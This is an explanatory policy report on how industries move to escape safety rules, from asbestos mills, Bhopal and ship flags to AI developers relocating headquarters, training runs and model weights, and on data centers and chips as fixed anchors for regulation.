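Asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer when inhaled, is an older example, in which the rules protected workers rather than the surrounding air. In 1972 the United States set a permanent limit on workers' exposure to asbestos dust, and it tightened the limit later in the decade. Amatex, a Pennsylvania company that made asbestos textiles, opened mills in the Mexican border towns of Agua Prieta and Ciudad Juárez and supplied American customers from there. Such companies were under pressure from lawsuits as well as regulation, as growing numbers of sick workers sued them.

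Other parts of the asbestos trade mostly did not relocate, although they appear to have done so on a map. As European countries restricted and then banned asbestos, its use grew in Asia, and India became one of the largest importers. Indian factories used most of it to make cement roofing sheets for Indian buyers. The sheets are heavy and cheap, so shipping them across an ocean makes little sense. Weak rules allowed the Indian industry to grow, but it had not left Europe to escape a dust limit. Asbestos cloth and yarn, by contrast, are light for their value, so a textile mill could move across the border and keep its old customers.

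Hazardous waste is even easier to move, because the owner wants to be rid of it and doesn't care much where it ends up. In the 1980s stricter rules made disposal expensive in rich countries, and traders offered to take waste to poorer ones for a small fraction of the price. In 1988 Nigerian officials discovered that an Italian businessman had arranged to store thousands of drums of toxic waste in a yard in the small port of Koko. The landowner received about $100 a month in rent.

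Governments responded with the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty, in force since 1992, that imposes duties on countries when hazardous waste crosses a border. The exporting country must notify the importing country and any country on the route, and must not let the shipment start until it has written consent. If the exporter's conduct makes the shipment illegal, the exporting country must normally take it back. An amendment in force since 2019 also bans exports of hazardous waste from OECD countries, the European Union and Liechtenstein to all other countries, but it binds only the members that have accepted it.

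The American battery trade shows the convention's limits. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Even if the United States and Mexico had both accepted the 2019 ban, it would not cover shipments between them, because Mexico belongs to the OECD. The convention also permits members to trade waste with non-members under separate agreements that meet its standards. It regulates waste but not factories, so a company that wants to avoid its rules on exporting old batteries could build a smelter abroad and recycle batteries collected there.

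### Why Union Carbide made pesticide in Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, a tank at a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical, over the surrounding neighbourhoods. The gas killed several thousand people within days. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian business that ran the plant. People often cite the disaster as an example of what happens when companies choose to put dangerous plants in countries with weak rules.

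The history of the Bhopal plant doesn't fit well with the idea that weak regulation drew Union Carbide to India. The company had done business there since the 1930s, when it sold batteries, and it built the plant in 1969 to supply Indian farmers with pesticide. The Indian government wanted companies to manufacture in India instead of importing, and in the 1970s it licensed Union Carbide's local business to make the pesticide itself. That led to the production of methyl isocyanate at the site from about 1980. If weak regulation had been the reason for the plant, one would expect Union Carbide to have sent the pesticide back to the United States or closed its American production. It did neither, and it went on making methyl isocyanate at its plant in Institute, West Virginia.

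At the time of the Bhopal disaster, the United States also had no safety-plan rule that a company could escape by operating in India. In 1990, partly in response to the disaster, Congress ordered the federal accident-prevention programme that now covers chemical plants. American plants already faced other pressures that the Indian plant largely avoided, including stronger workplace inspection and the prospect of large court damages.

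Weak regulation mattered a great deal once the plant was running. By 1984 the business was losing money and had cut staff and maintenance. On the night of the leak, the refrigeration system that should have kept the tank cool was switched off, and the flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service. Thousands of people lived just outside the fence and had not been told what to do in an emergency. A regulator that enforced duties like those in Seveso III would have had reason to halt production, but the owner could credibly have threatened to close the plant. According to later accounts, managers had tried to sell it that year and, when they found no buyer, planned to dismantle its main units and ship them to another developing country.

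Bhopal helps show how a dangerous plant can deteriorate under weak rules, but it is poor evidence that weak rules attract such plants.

### From pollution rules to safety plans

The pollution studies are further evidence that industrial operators can escape the rules without closing a plant. Owners can move some of its existing work elsewhere, as well as their next investment. Hanna's figures suggest that American manufacturers expanded abroad modestly.

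It is much less certain how far the numbers apply to accident-prevention plans. Ederington and colleagues thought that the reasoning behind their results would hold for any regulation, but they left health and safety rules for others to test. Industries with cheap plants would probably still respond more than those with expensive ones, but the size of the response may differ.

Companies pay for pollution control, and most of the benefit goes to other people. But an explosion also destroys the company's own plant and may kill its staff, so a careful owner would pay for some of the precautions in a safety plan even if no law required them. Only the spending that the law adds gives the company a reason to move, so safety-plan rules would probably displace less industry than pollution rules that cost the same.

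The largest American figures also come from a law that was strict in one county and lenient in another. Seveso III applies throughout the European Union, and the American accident-prevention rules apply in every state. A chemical company that wants to avoid them has to leave the whole territory, which is a far more expensive move than the ones that Greenstone and Curtis measured. (Shipowners have an easier way out, because they can register a vessel under another country's flag.)

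Safety-plan rules could have the opposite effect where they burden new plants. Cropper and colleagues found job losses only after the American law became much stricter for new and expanding plants. Britain's review of safety reports before construction also applies to new plants, and the delay may cost a company more than the report itself.

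## Safety rules for ships, drilling rigs and aircraft

Governments can require safety plans for operations that have no fixed site. Shipping companies have had to write them since the late 1990s, although their ships move constantly and an owner can change which country's rules apply to a ship without changing its route. Drilling rigs and airliners also cross borders under safety rules. In each case, governments have had to attach the duty to something other than a fixed address.

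### The shipping company's plan

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry blamed managers ashore as well as the crew. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, later adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which became compulsory for passenger ships and tankers in 1998 and for most other large merchant ships by 2002.

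The ISM Code places the duty on a company, which Deutsche Flagge's *ISM Code* defines as the ship's owner, or a manager or charterer that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship. The company writes a safety management system. According to the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code*, the system must include instructions for running the ship safely, clear lines of authority between ship and shore, and procedures for emergencies, accident reports and internal audits.

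The country that registers the ship, called the flag state, then checks the system. The IMO guidelines in Overheid.nl's *Verifying compliance with the ISM code* require it to determine that the system conforms to the Code and achieves the Code's safety objectives. If satisfied, the flag state issues a Document of Compliance to the company and a Safety Management Certificate to each ship. Many flag states delegate this work to classification societies, which are private organisations that survey ships.

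This is recognisably the same method as a chemical safety report, except that the authority reviewing the plan is one the company has chosen.

### Flags of convenience

Each country sets its own conditions for registering ships. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. Some countries run open registries, which accept ships whose owners are based elsewhere. Critics call the flags of these countries "flags of convenience". American owners began moving ships to the Panamanian flag in the 1920s, in some cases to serve alcohol to passengers during Prohibition. Liberia opened its registry in 1948.

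Shipowners who change flag may save on taxes and crew wages, and some flag states have also offered undemanding inspections. Changing flag is about the cheapest form of jurisdictional arbitrage. The owner files papers and pays fees, and the ship keeps the same cargoes and managers, whereas moving the refinery in the earlier example would have cost its owner $7 billion.

The flag state has little reason to be strict. It earns money from each registration, the owner can move the ship to a competing registry, and if the ship breaks up, the oil will probably reach another country's coast.

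### Inspection in port

In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate port state control, the inspection of visiting foreign ships. Their agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), now has 27 members. Paris MoU (2026) describes port state control as a means of enforcement when a ship's owner and flag state have failed in their responsibility.

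Inspectors check the ship and its certificates against international rules. They can order repairs and detain the ship until the crew has made them. A detained ship earns nothing while its owner still pays for the crew and the loan, so detention costs the owner money even without a fine. According to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found faults in 9,879. They detained ships in 688 inspections (4.18 percent) and banned 19 ships from the region's ports.

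| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run the largest open registries, and their ships accounted for just over a third of these inspections. All three are on the Paris MoU's white list, the best of its three grades. The registries with very bad records are small. Port inspections probably help explain the difference, because officers use a flag's record when deciding which ships to inspect, and owners of valuable ships don't want a flag that attracts inspectors. An owner can still choose a lenient flag, but doing so causes more delays than it used to.

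Inspectors deliberately look for unsafe ships, so detention rates do not measure how many ships at sea are unsafe. The rates also vary between regions for reasons that may have little to do with the ships. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* gives a rate of 3.53 percent from 35,546 inspections, while the US Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives 0.85 percent from 8,999.

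The Asia-Pacific figures also give some idea of how well an inspector can judge a company's plan from a visit to one of its ships. Inspectors there examined about two-thirds of the ships that called in the region. Failures of the safety management system were the second most common fault serious enough to justify detention, after defects in fixed fire-extinguishing equipment. An inspector on board can't watch the managers in their office, but seized valves and a crew that doesn't know the emergency procedures are good evidence that the written system isn't working. In 2026 the Tokyo MOU began publishing lists of high-performing and under-performing companies, which should make it harder for a bad operator to escape its record by changing flags.

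The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping at a port, and so fall outside its regular inspections. The law of the sea generally lets foreign ships pass through a country's territorial waters if they do so peacefully. Both regional bodies also report a rise in fraudulent registrations, where a ship flies the flag of a country that has not registered it. Such a ship may have no flag state checking its safety plan.

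### Drilling rigs

A mobile drilling rig often has a flag too, but Britain reviews the rig's safety plan itself. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the owner of a mobile rig must send a safety case to the British authority at least three months before moving the rig in British waters to operate there, and may not make that move until the authority has accepted it. If the authority later demands changes and rejects the owner's revisions, it can suspend the safety case, and the rig must then stop work. The owner must keep copies of the safety case on the rig and at an address in Great Britain.

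Offshore's *Safety Case approved for Well-Safe jackup* describes how the decommissioning company Well-Safe Solutions had to complete a safety case for the British regulator when it brought a rig from a Norwegian shipyard to Scotland. The requirement applied even though the rig had already worked in other waters.

The United States relied much more on the flag state, and the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster showed the weakness of that arrangement. Transocean, the rig's owner, registered it in the Marshall Islands in 2005, according to MPR News' *Transocean contributed to Gulf disaster* (2011). On 20 April 2010, the rig was drilling a well for BP off Louisiana when gas from the well exploded. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

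The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) sets out who was supposed to check the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Transocean had day-to-day responsibility and needed a safety management system under the ISM Code. The Marshall Islands, as the flag state, had to verify that the rig met international standards, and delegated the surveys to two classification societies. The Coast Guard carried out limited examinations and relied heavily on the flag state, while a separate US agency regulated the drilling.

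The rig had every certificate it needed on the day of the explosion. The Coast Guard had examined it in 2008 and 2009 without identifying any safety concerns. But investigators found that Transocean had not recertified the blowout preventer, which was meant to seal the well in an emergency, for more than ten years, although the manufacturer called for recertification every three to five years. The crew had also set some gas detectors not to sound an alarm, so that false alarms would not wake people. The chain of command was unclear too, and after the explosions the captain asked another manager for permission to disconnect the rig from the well.

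The investigators concluded that the Marshall Islands had "effectively abdicated" its inspection duties by delegating all of them without sending its own officials aboard to check. The Marshall Islands disputed the report (Konrad, *Marshall Islands Responds Critically To USCG Deepwater Investigation Report*, 2011). The Commandant of the Coast Guard also rejected part of the criticism, because the investigators had not identified any specific international guideline that the Marshall Islands had failed to meet (Winston & Strawn, *U.S. Coast Guard Issues its Final Action on the Deepwater Horizon*, 2011). The Commandant suggested that the guidelines themselves might need improving. Inadequate guidelines are arguably more worrying, because a flag state could follow them and still miss faults like these.

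The United States had authority over the rig even though it was mobile, because the well was on the American continental shelf and federal law allowed the government to set conditions for any rig working there. BP could hire a different rig, but it could not drill that oil from another country's waters. American regulations nonetheless required a much less rigorous examination for a foreign-flagged rig than for an American one. Britain had the same kind of authority over visiting rigs and used it to require a plan that its own regulator had accepted. After the disaster, the Commandant approved a recommendation to evaluate a safety-case approach for rapidly changing technologies.

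### Tankers and the American market

The *Exxon Valdez*, a single-hull tanker, ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act required new tankers trading in American waters to have double hulls, so that damage to the outer hull in a collision or grounding might not reach the cargo. It phased out existing single-hull tankers between 1995 and 2015, according to their age, size and design. It also required owners to submit spill response plans to the federal government.

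These rules applied to foreign tankers as well as American ones, so an owner could not avoid them by registering a ship in another country. An owner who did not comply had to give up deliveries to the United States, the world's largest oil importer. A tanker can trade for more than twenty years, and one that cannot enter American ports is worth less to its owner and any later buyer. So even an owner with no immediate plans to deliver there had some reason to order a double-hulled ship.

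In 1992 the IMO adopted its own rule requiring new tankers worldwide to have double hulls or a design that gave equivalent protection. American pressure strongly influenced this decision. If the United States had been a small importer, owners could have kept a few compliant ships for its trade and left the rest of the fleet unchanged.

The act left some room for avoidance. Until 2015, single-hull tankers could still supply American customers without entering an ordinary port, either by unloading at an offshore deepwater port or by transferring their oil to other vessels in designated zones more than 60 miles from the coast.

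### Airlines and the European market

The European Union puts similar pressure on airlines. Under international aviation standards, an airline has its own safety management system, and the authority in its home country oversees it. If the EU finds the airline or that authority inadequate, it can put the airline on its Air Safety List. According to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, listed airlines may not fly to, from or over EU territory. Ships can avoid such pressure by passing a coast without stopping, but the overflight ban prevents airlines from doing the same.

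After the June 2026 update, 154 airlines were on the EU's list of banned airlines. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries where the EU judged official oversight inadequate, 22 came from Russia, and six had been banned individually (The Brussels Times, *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*, 2026). A whole-country ban hurts even well-run airlines if their national authority is weak, which gives them a reason to press for better supervision.

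The Commission maintains that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the list. Kyrgyzstan is some evidence for this, though its airlines, all banned in 2006, stayed on the list until 2026. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that the Kyrgyz authority had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, to help get the ban lifted.

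An airline banned by the EU can still sell flights to Europe if it hires an aircraft and crew from an airline that is not banned. The EU allows this because the airline operating the flight meets EU standards, even if the aircraft carries the banned airline's name.

### What arrives when a customer uses an AI model

To make money, a tanker has to reach a port, a rig has to reach an oilfield and an airliner has to reach an airport. Officials there can examine the equipment that might cause an accident and stop it from operating, regardless of the flag or headquarters the owner has chosen.

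A company selling an AI service over a network also needs customers, so a large market can set conditions for the sale, as some AI laws do. But the model itself doesn't have to enter that market. A customer in Paris can send a question to a data center in another country, where the developer's computers run the model and send back an answer without the weights leaving the data center.

An official in France could still test the service by asking it questions, and might well discover a dangerous capability. But the official would learn very little from the answers about how the developer protects the weights from theft, or whether its staff follow the company's safety framework. A port inspector can tell a lot about a shipping company's management from a broken fire pump, but the text that an AI service sends to a customer contains no obvious equivalent.

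Blocking an AI service is also a weaker penalty than detaining a ship. A tanker held in Rotterdam cannot deliver oil to Singapore, but a developer whose service France has blocked can still sell the same model everywhere else. The strength of the threat therefore depends on how much revenue the developer would lose in the countries that block it.

Some developers instead publish their weights for anyone to download. When a copy reaches a country, officials there can study it for as long as they like, but seizing it would not affect the other copies.

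The airline list offers a partial solution to the inspection problem. The EU can judge a foreign authority's supervision without inspecting every aircraft that authority has certified. Similarly, a government could admit an AI service only if a regulator it trusted in the developer's home country had examined the developer. That regulator would need to be competent and have access to the developer's offices and records, because a certificate from a lax regulator would be as unreliable as one from a lax flag state.

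A model that a company uses only internally fails the arrival test altogether. The company can still earn money from it, for instance by using it to write software or help design the next product, and customers abroad may buy the results. Blocking those products would put pressure on the company, but inspecting them would reveal little about the model. An inspector would need access to the company's systems and staff to examine the model and the precautions around it.

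## Which parts of AI development can move

An AI developer can move some parts of its work in minutes, while others would take years. It could send a finished model overseas within an hour, but it might lose many of its researchers if it asked them to relocate. Each part also falls under different rules, so a company may spend heavily to move one and still face the rule it wanted to avoid.

The times and costs below are rough estimates for a large developer with customers in several countries.

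| Component | Time to move | Main cost | Rules the move could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Weeks to months | Legal work and a shareholder vote | The old state's company law |
| Headquarters | Months to two years | New offices, and managers who refuse to go | Some taxes, and rules for companies with a head office there |
| Research staff | Months to years | Resignations and lost research time | Employment law, and rules on research done there |
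| Next training run | Months with rented chips, years if the developer has to build | Rent or construction, and delay | Rules on training within that territory |
| Model weights | Minutes to hours | Very little, apart from a greater risk of theft | Seizure or inspection of the local copy |
| Day-to-day operation for users | Days to months | Spare chips in another place | Rules on data centers in that territory |
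| Published open weights | None, since anyone can download them | Loss of control over the copies | Any later order to withdraw the model |

None of these moves helps much against a law that applies to selling a service, because the customers stay where they are.

### Incorporation and headquarters

A company's place of incorporation is the state or country whose company law governs it. Many American companies incorporate in Delaware and do almost all their work elsewhere. According to Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, leaving Delaware once required unanimous shareholder approval, but since 2022 it has required only a simple majority. Tesla and SpaceX have since reincorporated in Texas, which did not require them to move any factories. Reincorporation changes the rules on matters such as shareholders' lawsuits against directors, but it would not exempt a company from a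 safety law that applies to whoever trains a model.

Moving a headquarters takes more effort, but OpenAI's leaders reportedly considered it in 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to restructure so that investors could own shares in its for-profit business. About $19 billion of funding depended on the plan. California's attorney general was investigating it, and a coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions argued that it might break the state's charity laws. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* describes talks about leaving if the state obstructed the restructuring. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move. SFist called the idea a "last-ditch" option and noted that OpenAI was spending millions on new offices in San Francisco.

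In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which took effect that October, OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit's headquarters in California and to put the new for-profit company's headquarters there too. In return, the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring. The commitment is subject to the boards' legal duties, so OpenAI could still move either headquarters, but it must give the state 21 days' written notice first.

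Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that California had also secured safety concessions. Under the memorandum, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board keeps the power to halt a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before making any important change to the committee's authority. The committee could already halt releases, so California mainly gained a say in what happens to that power. The state still asked for safety commitments despite the talk of leaving.

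The part in question was OpenAI's headquarters, and the reason for moving it was charity law. It isn't clear that moving would have solved the problem, because the memorandum bases the attorney general's authority on OpenAI's charitable assets and business in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit was already a Delaware corporation. Moving would have helped even less with avoiding SB 53, whose coverage depends on training compute, not on where a developer has its headquarters.

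Researchers are probably a stronger reason to stay than offices. In the memorandum, OpenAI attributes much of its growth to being in California, where it has access to talent and ideas. It had an obvious reason to flatter the state, but if it had moved, competitors in San Francisco would have been quick to hire anyone who didn't want to leave.

Inference Magazine argues that this tie will weaken as AI systems do more of the intellectual work, since a company can run them in any data center with room. The company would still have managers and shareholders in particular places and need to do business in large markets. If the argument is right, moving research could become more like moving a training run, where the main difficulty is finding enough chips.

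### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little human help. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore. It laid off most of its other 80 or so employees in China and blocked users there.

This took a few months, but Manus was an easy company to move. It had only about 120 employees in China, and it built its product on other companies' models, so it had no large training runs to relocate. For the same reason, it was not a frontier developer.

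In *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, Gordon (2026) suggests two possible reasons for Manus's move to Singapore. Both involve American rules, and Gordon doesn't mention a safety rule. The first is that the United States largely bars investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury was looking into a funding round that included the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark. The second is that a company in Singapore might find it easier to obtain advanced Nvidia chips.

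In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation the next month. According to Quartz (2026), the main question was whether Manus's incorporation in Singapore had put the deal beyond Beijing's reach. In March, officials called two of Manus's founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving China. In April, China's main economic planning agency ordered Meta and Manus to undo the deal, although former Manus employees were already working for Meta in Singapore.

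Meta complied. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that Manus became independent again on 1 September, with its founders in charge, after earlier shareholders including Tencent bought it back for $2 billion. In October it raised more than $500 million. *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可杨, 2026) identifies the parent that announced the funding as a Beijing company. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) adds that Manus had reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which would prepare for a Hong Kong share listing.

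Manus had moved its headquarters, key staff and its service to users. Beijing could still undo the sale because it had power over the founders once they returned and officials considered the technology Chinese. Gordon expects some founders to respond by setting up abroad from the start. Like the unbuilt refinery in the earlier example, a new company has little to leave behind.

### Training in a distant data center

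Engineers don't need to be near the chips they use. They can send their code and training data to a data center, then start and monitor the training run over a network. At intervals, the computers save a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights and everything else needed to resume the run after a fault. Engineers can also copy a checkpoint to another site with suitable chips and continue the run there.

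Chinese developers have used data centers abroad to get around American limits on chip exports. In early 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They planned to train a model on Nvidia chips there and take it home. Larger Chinese companies rented whole data centers in the region.

A gap in American law made this possible. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that the US export-control agency had concluded in several opinions since 2009 that it had no power over cloud services. A seller needed a licence to ship an advanced chip to Beijing, but a data center in Malaysia could rent the same chip to a Beijing company without one. IAPS estimates that such access could increase the compute available to China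 by at least 60 percent in 2026. Senator McCormick's office (2025) promoted a bill that would let the US Commerce Department require a licence for these rentals.

The department issued its own rule in November 2026. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, describes its two main parts. Sellers need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Data centers anywhere also need a licence to provide more than a certain amount of compute to a company headquartered in China.

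*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) gives that amount as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, would reach it. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips, so a Chinese developer could not do one at a single unlicensed site.

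The rule took effect on 19 November and soon affected lending and chip supply. Faisal reports that four loans to data center companies, totalling $7.8 billion, faced delays or extra checks, though there were no reports of lenders cancelling a deal. Nvidia told partners in the region that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were shifting part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, expects that Congress may add more export controls through the annual defence bill.

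Only the training runs moved in this case. The companies kept their headquarters and most of their staff in China, where they remained subject to Chinese law. They moved the runs to get chips, and no safety rule was involved. But a developer trying to avoid a rule on training could use the same method if it could find a country with enough chips and a government willing to let it use them.

### Splitting one training run between sites

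A developer may not need all its chips in one place. Most large training runs have used a single site because the chips must constantly exchange results. In the usual method, groups of chips process different pieces of text, then average the weight changes they have computed after each step.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each change to a weight takes up two bytes. One full set of changes is then 2 terabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send over an internet link carrying 10 gigabits per second. If each training step takes ten seconds, the chips would sit idle nearly all the time.

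Large companies deal with this by using much faster links. At 10 trillion bits per second, the 2 terabytes would arrive in less than two seconds. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. That November, Microsoft announced that it had connected large AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre to work on the same training run. The research group Epoch AI judged in 2025 that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run, far larger than any at the time, over about two dozen American sites.

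Developers without such links can exchange results less often. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. If each step takes ten seconds, the sites exchange data every 83 minutes. In a 2025 version, the sites keep training while they send the data, so even the 27-minute transfer might be tolerable.

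Developers have completed only much smaller runs this way. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train a model with 10 billion weights. In March 2026 the Templar project published Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that participants had trained over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly 1/200 of the threshold in SB 53.

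Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to divide. The model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Separate computers can produce the attempts without much contact with one another. Prime Intellect used this approach in May 2025 to train a model with 32 billion weights on computers that contributors around the world had volunteered.

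Splitting a training run across sites could get around a rule that counts the chips at each site separately, because a developer could stay below the limit at every site. It wouldn't get around a law like SB 53, which counts the total compute. A developer that split its run among four countries would also have to deal with four governments, any of which could shut down the part in its own country.

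### Weights and the service to users

A developer can move a trained model very easily. The trillion-weight model in the example is a 2-terabyte file, so the 10-gigabit link could send a copy abroad in 27 minutes. A checkpoint from an unfinished run also includes the records needed to resume training, so it might be seven times as large and take about three hours to send.

Developers have good reasons to keep few copies of a model's weights, though. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, someone posted the weights online within about a week. A developer that rushed its most valuable model to a less secure site to escape a regulator might lose it to theft. The developer's staff and records, which an inspector would also want to see, would stay behind.

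The service to users is harder to move. Just loading the weights in this example would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips, and a popular service needs many thousands of chips. A developer that already rents data centers in several countries could redirect its users within days if it had spare capacity. Distance matters fairly little, since a signal can cross the Atlantic and return in under a tenth of a second.

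Nobody has to move published weights abroad, since people in many countries may download them on the first day. No government can recall every copy, so a safety rule for open models has to take effect before publication. A developer might try to avoid the rule by publishing through a foreign office, but that would not help if the rule applied to whoever trained the model.

### Do safety rules make developers leave?

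OpenAI has told the UK that companies decide where to train models partly based on each country's rules. Its warning that training could go elsewhere is plausible, but a company lobbying over those rules has a reason to give that warning whether or not the rules would change its plans.

Some rules, such as British copyright law, depend on where training happens. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for using its pictures to train an image generator. In 2025 Getty dropped the training claim because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The case doesn't show that Stability AI chose its training site to avoid British copyright law.

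OpenAI has also talked about leaving the European Union over its planned AI law, which deals with safety. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave if it could not comply (Reuters, cited in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). That would have been a market withdrawal. Within days, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

No frontier developer made any of the moves described here to escape a safety rule, but this is only weak evidence that such rules will never drive developers away. SB 53 is mild and took effect in January 2026, so developers have had little reason or time to leave because of it. It would also be hard to detect if a developer quietly moved a training run to another jurisdiction.

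## Data centers, power supply and chips as fixed anchors

A frontier developer can copy its model weights to another country in minutes, but it can train its next model only where there are enough chips and enough electricity to run them. Data centers and their power connections are AI's closest equivalent to a refinery. They are anchors, meaning assets that AI development needs and that are costly or impossible to move.

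### A training site in Texas

OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, is one of the largest in the world. It is part of Stargate, a group of sites OpenAI is developing with partners including the cloud company Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the eight buildings and their equipment cost about $31.2 billion. The computers can draw 824 megawatts, slightly more than the average demand of the city of San Diego, and cooling takes additional power.

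Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips at the Abilene site and about 100,000 of an earlier model, the B200. Together they have the computing power of about 1.02 million H100s, the chip researchers use as a common unit. If every chip ran at full speed, the site could reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 27 hours.

Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives a power estimate about an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

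Construction at Abilene was fast. Workers began clearing the land at the end of May 2024, and the first building was running by late September 2025, sixteen months later. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings started up around 1 November 2026. By then Abilene was only the third-largest site by power. Epoch AI estimates that the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, can draw 1,246 megawatts. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

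### Why power takes years

At Abilene, the buildings went up faster than the grid connection. When the first one opened, a 200-megawatt substation could supply two buildings, but the much larger one for the rest of the site was unfinished. It did not look complete in satellite images until the following July. Meanwhile, the site got its own gas-fired power plant.

A grid connection takes a long time partly because a data center this size can disrupt the power supply to other customers. The utility has to work out what would happen if a load as big as a city's suddenly switched on or off. Other projects are usually waiting for studies too, and when one drops out, engineers may have to redo the calculations for those behind it. The utility may then have to build new transmission lines, which require permits and the use of other people's land.

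Electricity itself may also be in short supply. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that regional grids in the United States typically keep only about 15 percent more capacity than they need (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants more power for its data centers, so it has an interest in drawing attention to any shortage.

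A large transformer, which lowers a transmission line's voltage to a level a site can use, can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Manufacturers build each one to order from a special grade of steel, and in the mid-2020s buyers commonly waited two to four years. Large gas turbines are at least as hard to get, because three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of them, and only a few foundries can cast blades that survive the heat inside. Turbine makers were also slow to expand because earlier booms had left them with factories they did not need.

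DC Hub's *Oracle/OpenAI Stargate Abilene Expansion +600MW* estimates that a new project in the Abilene area would wait 59.5 months for power. This is a rough figure for the whole area, and Abilene's first building shows that a developer with an existing substation and its own turbines can get power much sooner. But a newcomer may not find a spare substation.

When power is scarce, a developer has reason to keep a site that already has it and to build the next one wherever electricity is available soonest, which may be abroad.

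### Where the chips come from

A developer that moved overseas would still need chips from the same few companies. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* tracks five main designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Nvidia alone accounts for more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Most of these designers don't manufacture their own chips. They send the designs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon wafers in many layers, using extreme ultraviolet light for the finest ones. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print with this light.

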